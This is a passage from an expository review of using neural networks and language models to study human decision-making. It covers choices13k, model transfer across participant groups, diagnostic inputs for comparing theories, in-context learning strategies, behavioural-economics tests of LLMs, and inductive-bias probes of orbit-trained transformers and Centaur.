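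A theory in which each option has a single value and people tend to choose the option with the higher value can't reproduce the circle, because A would need a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A. The closest fit gives all three the same value and predicts 50% for every pair, which leaves a gap of 17 points each time. Each of these three people follows the theory perfectly, and the gap exists only because they differ from one another. Researchers might wrongly conclude from it that the value of an option depends on what people compare it with.

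This matters for choices13k because most of the models in that study learned from shares. An unconstrained network can represent a circle, while a model that values each gamble separately can't, so some of the network's advantage could come from averaging over different people. Peterson and colleagues have some evidence that averaging isn't the full explanation, because their mixture also predicted better than prospect theory after they adjusted both to individual participants.

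### How well do theories and black boxes transfer?

Thomas and colleagues compared two main sources of data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) studied transfer between many sources in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They collected valuations of two-prize lotteries from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers, averaging about 2,750 answers per group. They compared expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with two black boxes, a random forest and kernel regression, which bases each prediction mainly on similar lotteries. They didn't test neural networks.

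Within a group, the black boxes predicted slightly better than the theories. Both black boxes had lower held-out error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Compared with the random forest's error, the average error was 1.06 times as large for cumulative prospect theory and 1.21 times as large for expected utility.

The researchers then fitted each model to one group and measured its error on another, which they call the transfer error. They also adjusted this error in two ways. Normalised transfer error is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the compared models reaches when fitted to the new group, to account for some groups being harder to predict. Transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by the model's own error when refitted to the new group, so it measures how much refitting would help.

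With 44 groups, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one group for fitting and another for testing. For each model, the researchers took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the transfer errors across these pairs. If a new group resembles a random draw from the same source as the others, the transfer error to it will fall inside this range at least 81% of the time. A newer version of the work, in co-author Wu's dissertation, *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), has a tighter formula that raises this guarantee to 86%.

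The upper end of the range was about twice as high for the black boxes as for the theories. The ranges overlapped, so a black box doesn't always transfer worse. But the random forest's error was sometimes much higher than that of cumulative prospect theory and rarely much lower. The difference shrank when the models learned from three groups at once. The black boxes and the theories differed even more in transfer deterioration, and refitting helped the black boxes much more.

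A flexible model can pick up the habits of one group, but Andrews and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gap, because cumulative prospect theory can also fit most patterns of valuation for two-prize lotteries. They also found that the transfer errors of theories and black boxes were indistinguishable among thirty of the groups, all from one study that used almost exactly the same 27 lotteries in 30 countries.

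They suggest that what matters is whether the people change or the lotteries do, and give an example similar to this one. A group values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. Expected utility fits this with the utility function z^0.58, and a decision tree fits it by predicting 3 for every lottery. If a second group values the same lottery at 4, both models are wrong by 1. But suppose a third group is offered a lottery that pays 20 with a 10% chance and 10 otherwise, and values it at 11. The tree still predicts 3, although the lottery can't pay less than 10, while expected utility predicts 10.9. Expected utility comes closer because its structure relates one lottery to another, whereas the tree has learned nothing about lotteries it hasn't seen.

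A theory's structure therefore helps with new problems, but it helps little when people answer the same problems differently. The results for BEAST, a psychological theory, fit this explanation. Its error rose from 0.98 on laboratory choices to 2.53 on online ones, nearly as high as the laboratory-trained network's error.

Liang, who worked on the transfer study, cites a similar finding about cash-transfer programmes, where structured economic models gave better policy recommendations in new settings than black boxes did. She thinks more evidence is needed to establish how widely the result applies.

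### Checks before interpreting a gap

The most useful check is a second dataset that differs from the first in one known respect. Researchers can give the same problems to a different group to see whether the gap depends on who answered, or give new problems to a similar group to see whether the network's advantage extends beyond the problems it learned from. In both cases they should check the inputs where the gap was large, because a network can keep its overall advantage while the gap that suggested a new theory disappears.

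To test whether a gap comes from averaging, researchers can fit the theory to each person separately, average the resulting predictions, and compare that average with the network's predictions. In the three-person example, the averaged predictions are 67% for every pair, so the gap disappears without any change to the theory. This method requires enough choices from each person to estimate the theory's parameters reliably. The choices13k participants each saw only 20 problems, which is too few for a theory with many parameters.

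Researchers can also retrain the network several times, with different random starting weights and different random samples of participants. If five networks predict 58%, 90%, 71%, 84% and 63% for the same problem, the gap there reflects the training more than it reflects people. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence that the gap reflects people, because the networks may all have learned the same bias. Thomas and colleagues trained four versions of their networks on choices13k, using two designs, each with and without the artificial choices from BEAST. The four versions had errors of 1.38 to 2.01 on laboratory choices, compared with 0.53 for the laboratory-trained network. Comparing the four only with one another could not have revealed a bias they shared.

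## How can a theory describe what a network has learned?

A network that has learned the habits of one group may be a poor guide to people in general, but researchers can still study what it has learned. The network then becomes the thing to explain, and researchers describe its behaviour by comparing it with what the theories predict.

Explaining a network is easier in one respect than explaining people. Researchers can obtain the network's prediction f̂(x) for any input they choose, including problems that no person has ever answered, whereas nobody can observe the true share f(x). The predictions usually contain no noise. A language model may answer differently each time, but researchers can repeat the question as often as they like.

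Researchers first choose two or more theories that might describe the network. Then they find diagnostic inputs, on which the theories' predictions differ, run the network on them, and measure which theory's prediction is closest to the network's output. They do this for several kinds of input, because a network can match one theory on some inputs and another on others.

### Why ordinary inputs are not enough

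When people choose between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100, expected-utility theory and prospect theory both predict that 32% will gamble. A network that outputs 32% matches both theories. If the prize rises to 160, the same formulas give different predictions. Expected utility gives the sure 40 and the gamble the same score, 3.61, so it predicts that 50% will gamble. Prospect theory gives the sure 40 a score of 6.00 and the gamble 8.40, and predicts 92%. A network that outputs 55% here is close to the expected-utility prediction and far from the prospect-theory one.

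An input can't separate two theories by more than their predictions differ. If d is the absolute difference between two predictions, then for theories g₁ and g₂

d(f̂, g₁) − d(f̂, g₂) ≤ d(g₁, g₂)

and the same holds with g₁ and g₂ swapped. Where the theories agree, the right-hand side is zero, so the network is equally close to both whatever it outputs. A thousand inputs of this kind provide no more information about which theory fits better than one does.

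A high overall score can be misleading. Suppose two theories, g₁ and g₂, agree on 950 of 1,000 test problems, and the network's outputs match g₂ on all 1,000. Then g₁ matches 95% of the outputs, and researchers who tested only g₁ might think it describes the network almost completely.

Diagnostic inputs may lie outside the network's training distribution, because theories that describe familiar problems equally well often disagree only on strange ones. The network's outputs on these inputs still show how it behaves, but they may have little to do with the people whose choices it learned from.

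### Following rewards or completing patterns

Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, applied the method to what appear to be the same data that Eckstein and colleagues used to study learning rules. The 965 participants repeatedly opened one of four doors, each hiding between 1 and 98 points, and the amounts drifted over time. The researchers trained a recurrent network to predict a person's next choice from their last four choices and the points they received. They tested it on people who were not in the training data.

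The researchers compared the network with two simpler models. One was ordinary reward learning, which predicts that people will tend to open doors with high learned values. The other was a trained network that received the sequence of doors but not the points. Because it is a trained network, it isn't a theory in the sense used so far, and the researchers had to test it to learn what it does. They found that it completes patterns. For example, after doors 1-1-1-1 or 1-2-3-4, it gives door 1 the highest probability.

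The network predicted 72.3% of choices correctly, compared with 68.2% for the reward-learning model and 69.9% for the model that ignores rewards. These scores compare each model with people, so they don't show which of the simpler models the network resembles. The recorded games would not have helped much either when one door was clearly the best, because people then kept opening it, as both simpler models predict.

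Fintz and colleagues therefore made up sequences of doors and points. The table shows the probability that each model gave to door 1 on the next round.

| Last four doors | Points received | Reward learning | Blind to rewards | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1-1 | 40-40-40-40 | 18% | 78% | 77% |
| 1-1-1-1 | 80-60-40-20 | 10% | 78% | 11% |
| 1-2-3-4 | 20-30-70-80 | 7% | 50% | 3% |
| 1-2-3-4 | 80-60-40-20 | 50% | 50% | 80% |

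When the points stayed at 40, the network's prediction matched that of the model that completes patterns. When the points from door 1 kept falling, or when door 4 had paid the most, it matched that of reward learning. The sequence in the bottom row doesn't distinguish the two models, because door 1 had paid the most and also completes the pattern. Fintz and colleagues conclude that the network relies on rewards when one option is clearly better, and on patterns when the rewards don't clearly favor one. Some of their other sequences gave mixed results.

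This is a reasonable summary of the network's outputs on these sequences, but it depends on how the researchers set up reward learning. They gave every door a starting value of 50, so four rewards of 40 lower door 1's value below that of the untried doors. With a starting value of 30, reward learning would also have favoured door 1, and the sequence would not have been diagnostic.

Fintz and colleagues also suggest that people mix the two strategies, but the simulations are weaker evidence for that. Someone who opens door 1 four times for 40 points may remember from earlier rounds that the other doors pay less. That person is following rewards, but a network that receives only four rounds has no information about the earlier ones, and will learn only that people in this position tend to stay. The network's 11% for the falling sequence is an extrapolation, since rewards drifted with a standard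 deviation of only 2.8 points and a door would hardly ever have dropped from 80 to 20 within four rounds.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Researchers who design a network's task can work out in advance how an ideal learner would behave. They have done this for in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this ability in small transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

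Each prompt was a series of 16 pairs (x, y), and the network had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The pairs followed the rule

y = w·x + ε

where x and w are lists of eight numbers, w·x is the sum of their products, and the noise ε has variance σ² = 0.25. The list w defines the task and stays the same throughout a prompt. During training, every task came from a fixed set of D lists, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴰ⁾, which the researchers had drawn at random from a normal distribution.

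An ideal learner could use the examples in two ways. It could assume that the task is one of the D training tasks, and average them according to how well each fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ cᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, with cᵢ proportional to exp{−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²}

No predictor has a lower expected error on the training tasks. Or it could assume that w might be any draw from the normal distribution, in which case the best estimate is ridge regression:

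ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X is the x of one example, y lists the corresponding outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a line much as least squares does, but pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. Later work calls the Bayesian average the memorising predictor and ridge regression the generalising predictor.

A small example shows how a prompt from outside the training set can distinguish the two predictors. Suppose x and w are single numbers, and the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3. If the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the memorising predictor estimates w as 1.00 and the generalising one as 0.95. Their predictions for x = 3 are nearly the same, at 3.0 and 2.9. If the examples are (1, 1.6) and (2, 3.2), they come from a task outside the training set. The memorising predictor still estimates 1.00, because w = 1 fits much better than w = 3, while the generalising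 predictor estimates 1.52. Their predictions for x = 3 are then 3.0 and 4.6.

Raventós and colleagues tested networks on old and new tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the memorising predictor, which was low on old tasks and high on new ones. With more training tasks, the network moved towards ridge regression. The researchers also compared the predictions themselves, which matters because two predictors can be equally accurate and still disagree.

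They found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks made the network's predictions more like the memorising predictor's, while above it, more training made them more like those of ridge regression. The result above the threshold is surprising because the network is trained to reduce its error on the training tasks, and the memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on them.

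The network may still have been memorising, but imprecisely, so that each stored task covered a small region around it. To test this, the researchers built a third predictor that replaces each training task with a cloud of similar ones, and they chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still predicted new tasks better than it did. Adding a rival theory is often more useful than adding inputs, because a comparison can only show which of the included theories is closest to the network.

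The comparison also becomes less informative when the number of training tasks is very large, because the memorising predictor comes to resemble ridge regression as the training tasks fill the space of possible tasks. Longer lists make the two predictors differ more, because there are many more possible tasks to cover. With about a million training tasks, the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as the lists grew from 8 to 32 numbers, while the network stayed close to ridge regression.

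### When does a network change strategy?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how networks move between the two strategies during training, using linear regression, a classification task and an urn task. In the urn task, the network receives a series of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the type of the next. The memorising predictor averages the urns from training, giving more weight to those that fit the draws. The generalising predictor counts the balls of each type so far and adds a small constant to each count.

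To place a network between the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G, the researchers calculated its relative distance:

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(f̂, G) − d(f̂, M)) / d(G, M)]

This is 0 if the network's outputs equal those of G and 1 if they equal those of M. A value of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the network may be halfway between the two predictors or equally far from both in some other direction. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the absolute distances.

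In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like M and networks trained on many behaved like G. Networks trained on an intermediate number behaved like G at first and like M later in training. In the process, they lost some of their ability to handle new tasks while getting better at the ones they were trained on.

The researchers then proposed a formula for the network's output:

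f̂(x) ≈ pM(x) + (1 − p)G(x), with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

The weight p on the memorising predictor depends on the number of training steps N and the number of tasks D:

η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so K_M grows with D. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the network's outputs.

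If η is 0, both predictors have equal weight, and if it is 3, the memorising predictor, M, has 95% of the weight. Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network behaves like the simpler predictor, G. As N grows, M's lower error outweighs the penalty, and the network switches to behaving like M. More tasks mean a larger penalty, so the switch comes later. In the urn task, the number of steps before the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts.

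In linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in outputs on average across a range of network sizes and task settings, including combinations of N and D that the researchers hadn't used to fit the three numbers. They never examined the network's weights, and they take this predictive power as support for their account. It supports the account as a description of how the outputs change, but it doesn't show that the network contains two predictors and averages them.

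The two groups disagree about networks trained on very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that such networks only move closer to ridge regression, and confirmed this for a smaller network over 2 million training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. Their curves showing this come from the urn task, so the choice of task may partly explain the disagreement. It's also hard for any finite experiment to rule out a later switch to memorising.

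So far the formula describes only prompts built from the training tasks, but the two predictors differ most on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose settings in which two predictors were enough. They mention an earlier study in which networks used four predictors on another task.

### Do language models predict that people maximise expected value?

Nobody can derive the ideal predictor for all of a language model's training data, so researchers compare these models with theories from psychology and economics. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 9,831 gambling problems from the choices13k dataset and asked them to predict what a participant would choose.

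When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61, so they were much closer to the theory than to the choices they were supposed to predict. GPT-4-Turbo gave similar results, and the three weaker models followed expected value less closely.

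The word "assume" in the paper's title summarizes these outputs and doesn't mean that anyone has found an assumption about human rationality inside the models. A correlation of 0.94 also isn't enough to distinguish expected value from a theory with slight risk aversion, because the two predict the same choice in most problems. Distinguishing them would require problems on which their predictions differ.

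The description also depends on the prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.28. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's answers without this reasoning. The mixture of theories that Peterson and colleagues had developed for people fitted best. One of its two sets of probability weights matched the stated probabilities, and the other was nearly flat, so a 1% chance counted about as much as a 99% chance. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to those of people.

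In a second experiment, the models had to infer people's preferences from their choices. Someone who takes one candy, X, over two others together probably likes X a lot, while someone who takes X when nothing else is on offer tells us little about their preferences. The models compared 47 such choices, and the researchers used the comparisons to rank the choices by how strongly they suggested a liking for X. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

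Of two theories of how to make these inferences, one estimates how much the person values X, and the other estimates the probability that X is their favourite. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with the two theories' predictions at 0.95 and 0.94, and people's correlated at 0.98 with both, so these choices could not show which theory better describes GPT-4o or people. When electric shocks replaced the candies, GPT-4o's correlations with the theories were 0.68 and 0.74, but its correlation with people was 0.87, so its answers share something with people's that neither theory captures.

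### Questions designed to catch people out

Psychologists have spent decades designing diagnostic inputs for people. One well-known pair of questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, you receive 1,000 and choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the second, you receive 2,000 and choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both questions, you choose between ending up with a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Someone who maximises the expected utility of the final amount should treat them alike, but most people take the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second.

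Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put questions of this kind to several families of language models and classified each answer as rational, human-like, or neither. On six questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave a human-like answer to one question and Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, newer and larger models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

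The result for preferences seems to conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, whose more capable models were closer to expected value, but the two studies used different inputs. Liu and colleagues used thousands of problems that few people have discussed, while the other study used Kahneman and Tversky's questions, which textbooks have repeated for decades. A language model may give the human answer to a famous question because it learned the answer along with the question. New questions with the same structure but different stories and amounts would help test this. Six questions is also a small sample, and the models named here date from 2024 or earlier.

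### What a fitted parameter can mean

Researchers can also fit a theory's parameters to a language model's choices, as they do with people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that the choices of nine models largely tracked expected value, but that a version of prospect theory fitted eight of them better. The problems that best distinguished the two theories offered a gamble and a sure amount with the same expected value. Expected value predicts indifference there, but most of the models chose the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time.

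In prospect theory, a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. The fitted values lay between 0.88 and 1.59, so these models showed little consistent loss aversion. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), by contrast, the fitted λ was 0.57 for Gemini-Pro, 3.89 for Claude Haiku, and 1,000 for both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Probably 1,000 was just the highest value the fitting program could return, and the choices didn't determine λ any more precisely. The theory's predictions still had a correlation of 1.00 with GPT-5.1's choices. A theory can therefore reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly even when one of its parameters has no useful interpretation.

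Varying one input in small steps can be more informative than fitting a number. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, repeated a field experiment in which applicants chose between a standard job and one with different working arrangements, such as working from home. As the difference in pay changed, the share of people choosing the alternative shifted gradually, while language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. A theory in which the arrangement has a fixed dollar value describes the abrupt switch well. It may also describe each person, because the gradual shift could come from averaging over applicants with different fixed values.

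### A treat or an everyday purchase

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested a theory that makes predictions about more than the final choice. According to this theory, developed by Bordalo and colleagues, people first decide what kind of problem they are facing. Jam can be a treat or an everyday purchase, depending on the shop. That category then changes how much weight they give to quality and price:

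value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

For a treat, the weight on quality, α_Q, rises relative to the weight on price, α_P.

The researchers asked 12 language models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The prompt might describe the purchase as a small reward or as an ordinary practical one. Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt described the purchase as a reward, on average more than twice as often. Such cues also make people more likely to choose the premium version.

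A much simpler theory would predict this too. Suppose the premium jam has 20 more points of quality than the standard jam and costs $4 more, and the weights are 1 for quality and 6 for price. The difference in value is 20 − 24 = −4, which favours the standard jam. If the cue changes the weights to 1.2 and 5, the difference becomes 24 − 20 = +4. If the cue leaves the weights alone and adds a bonus of 8 to anything premium, the difference is also +4. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the price. Adding a dollar to the price of the premium jam lowers the difference by 5 with the new weights, but by 6 with the bonus.

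Sun and colleagues made such changes to price and quality for ten of the models, with five types of cue. The treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue type. Both sensitivities moved the wrong way in 12%, and only one moved as predicted in the other 62%. If a coin flip had decided each direction, about 25% of the combinations would have matched the theory on both.

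The theory did better on its first step, in which the context determines the category. When the researchers listed eight other purchases before the question, the average share of premium choices was 49% if all eight were practical and 74% if all eight were treats. The cues also had their largest effect where the model was least certain without a cue. A fixed bonus wouldn't produce that pattern, so it doesn't describe the models well either.

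Sun and colleagues let four of the models reason step by step before answering. All four then changed their sensitivities as the theory predicts when the cue was to concentrate on the experience of using the product, but their responses to the other cues were inconsistent.

Sun and colleagues conclude that language models and people have different decision mechanisms, although they recognise that similar behaviour would not have shown that the mechanisms were the same. Their results are good evidence that the theory doesn't fully describe these models' choices. Their conclusion that the models differ from people is less secure, because they compared the models with the theory and with earlier experiments on people. To check it, researchers would have to give people the same products, prices and cues that the models received.

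## Does a network that predicts well follow the rule that the theory states?

A network whose outputs match a theory's predictions may not have learned the theory's rule, because the rule applies to far more inputs than researchers have tried. Researchers can test whether the network has learned it by changing the input or the task in ways that leave the rule true. If the network has learned the rule, its outputs should still match the theory's predictions after any such change.

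In the lottery example, expected-utility theory with u(x) = 0.57√x predicts that 32% of people gamble. The theory adds up utilities weighted by probability, so its prediction is the same whether a problem lists one 50% chance of 100 or two separate 25% chances of 100. A network that follows this rule should output 32% for both descriptions, but one that averages over similar training problems might not, because the two descriptions may resemble different problems.

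Researchers can also change the question to what sure amount the gamble is worth. According to the same theory, the answer is 25, since u(25) = 0.57 × 5 = 2.85, which is the gamble's score. A network that already works out utilities should need only a few examples to learn to answer such questions.

### A network trained on planetary orbits

Planetary motion suits this test because physicists know the rule. In the early seventeenth century, Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and this description predicts the planet's position very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also answers questions unrelated to the shape of an orbit.

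Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. The network received positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave the network each position as symbols for its bins, much as a language model receives words.

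The network predicted well in solar systems outside its training data. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of a baseline that assumed the planet did not move when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times lower when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

### Giving the network small new tasks

A learner with only a few examples has to extrapolate, and the patterns it tends to extrapolate are its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues used this to test for a rule, in a procedure they call an inductive-bias probe:

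1. List the quantities that, according to the theory, determine everything else about a situation. Together they are its state. For orbits, these are the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on those examples.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

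A simpler case from the same study shows the logic. A marker starts at the first of five positions on a line and moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. If the network keeps track of the position, each copy should give the two sequences the same output, however arbitrary the labels in its small dataset. Two scores measure this:

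R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Researchers need both scores, because a network that gave every input the same output would have a perfect R.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which each output was a weighted sum of the quantities in the state. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that received the state directly. The network's fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

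### The force law recovered from the network

The researchers then tested whether the network could predict force, which Newton's law gives directly. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of our solar system, giving it the true force on the planet at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly, while an oracle with access to the state predicted it well.

In a larger version, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

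| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance, and none of them can vary by more than a factor of two. Under Newton's law, the force falls by a factor of nearly 20,000 across the range of orbit sizes in the simulations, from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun.

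Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because all five samples came from one set of predictions by one fine-tuned network, and therefore from a single mapping. Getting a different formula each time suggests that no short formula describes that mapping. The search method can work, since it recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

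The oracle also had an advantage because it received the masses and the network did not. The force depends on mass, but a light planet and a heavy one at the same distance from the same sun move almost identically, so their positions reveal almost nothing about their masses. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass no longer mattered. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be inferred from the positions because both bodies move noticeably. The formula recovered from that network was m₁/e^r. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

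### Three explanations for a failed test

A network may fail such a test because it has no general rule and relies on many separate regularities. It may have a local rule that works well enough for its training task but differs from the theory's or holds only over a limited range. Or it may have learned the theory's rule, but the test did not reveal it.

Othello, a board game played on an 8-by-8 grid, provides an example of a local rule. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in a game, and its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. But it did badly on the inductive-bias probe, where a perfect score is 1. It scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, while a transformer not trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

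Despite those scores, the network appears to have learned something about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to report which player had more pieces, the one trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The trained network was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. This suggests that it learned enough about the board to sort positions by their legal moves, which is all its training task required.

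The study also includes a test that probably failed to elicit a rule that language models had learned. Vafa and colleagues gave three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values. The prompt did not mention that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though such models can recite Newton's law. Telling the models what the numbers meant would help show whether they had failed to apply the law or only to recognise that it was relevant.

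For a network that can't follow instructions, researchers can vary the amount of fine-tuning. If the network has already learned a rule and a few more examples bring it out, both D and R should rise. In Othello, increasing the examples from 10 to 500 raised the transformer's D from 0.36 to 0.85 but lowered its R from 0.86 to 0.58. The fine-tuned copies became better at telling boards apart but less consistent on the same board, which one would not expect if the network already had a complete representation of the board.

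### Can different training produce a more lawful network?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, the symbols for two neighbouring bins have no more in common than those for two distant ones, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. The researchers tested the published network with a linear probe, which looks for the weighted sum of internal numbers that best matches a given quantity. The best match to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In the coordinates the probe recovered, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that can't locate a planet accurately will struggle to calculate its distance from the sun, and therefore the force on it.

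The researchers therefore trained new transformers on simpler simulations, which had a single planet and gave its coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this, because the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

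| Positions available | Match to force (R²) | Match to the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with a hundred Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because, they say, a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between these networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one that looks less like Newton's law.

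The remedy may not work on the original problem. In the new simulations, the sun's mass was always the same, so two positions were enough to determine the next one. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions to infer how strongly the sun pulls.

The probe results also need care. When the time step Δt is short, the force per unit of mass is approximately

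(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

The horizontal and vertical parts of the force are each a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A network that retains the last two positions and predicts the next one accurately will therefore contain both parts in a form that a linear probe can find, even if it never calculates force as a separate step. The overall strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the close match to it is better evidence that the network calculates force.

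### Using physical theory to choose the inputs

Physical theory can also supply tests that need only the network's outputs. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, and a push in its direction of travel raises its speed by 10%. Under Newton's law, the planet moves onto an ellipse that reaches a distance of 1.53, and its later path depends only on its position and velocity just after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix points from the old and new orbits, and should predict badly until the old points drop out. A network that receives only two positions can't make this mistake once both come from after the push.

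Some of the changes that physics supplies would not distinguish Newton from Kepler. An orbit 8.8 times as large takes about 26 times as long, and six months is 26 weeks. A planet observed every six months on the larger orbit therefore traces the same pattern of points, 8.8 times as big, as one observed weekly on the smaller orbit. The network of Vafa and colleagues learned from both intervals, so its predictions for the two orbits should differ by that factor. If they didn't, that would be evidence against the network following any general rule of motion, but the correct scaling would not favour either account, because Kepler's third law also implies it.

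Chemistry allows a similar check, because chemists often write molecules as strings of letters and the same molecule can have several correct spellings. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC, and its boiling point of 78°C doesn't depend on the spelling. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan, Chen and Cho, *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, which found that language models make inconsistent predictions for different representations of one molecule. Those predictions must depend partly on the notation, not only on the molecule's structure.

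They also cite a more favourable result from 2023, in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbital data. Those researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design, so it only had to learn the force.

### What did Centaur learn about people?

The test is harder to set up with people because researchers don't know the true rule. The dispute over Centaur, the language model used earlier as a ready-made reference for revising theories, is largely about which changes it should still predict well under.

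Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, on Psych-101, the dataset that Oh and Gobet also used. Psych-101 describes, in ordinary English, 160 experiments with a total of 60,092 participants. They trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices, not the rest of the text.

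The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured each model's average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for existing cognitive models. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models gave it about 57%.

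They then changed the experiments in three ways:

| Change | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three options instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

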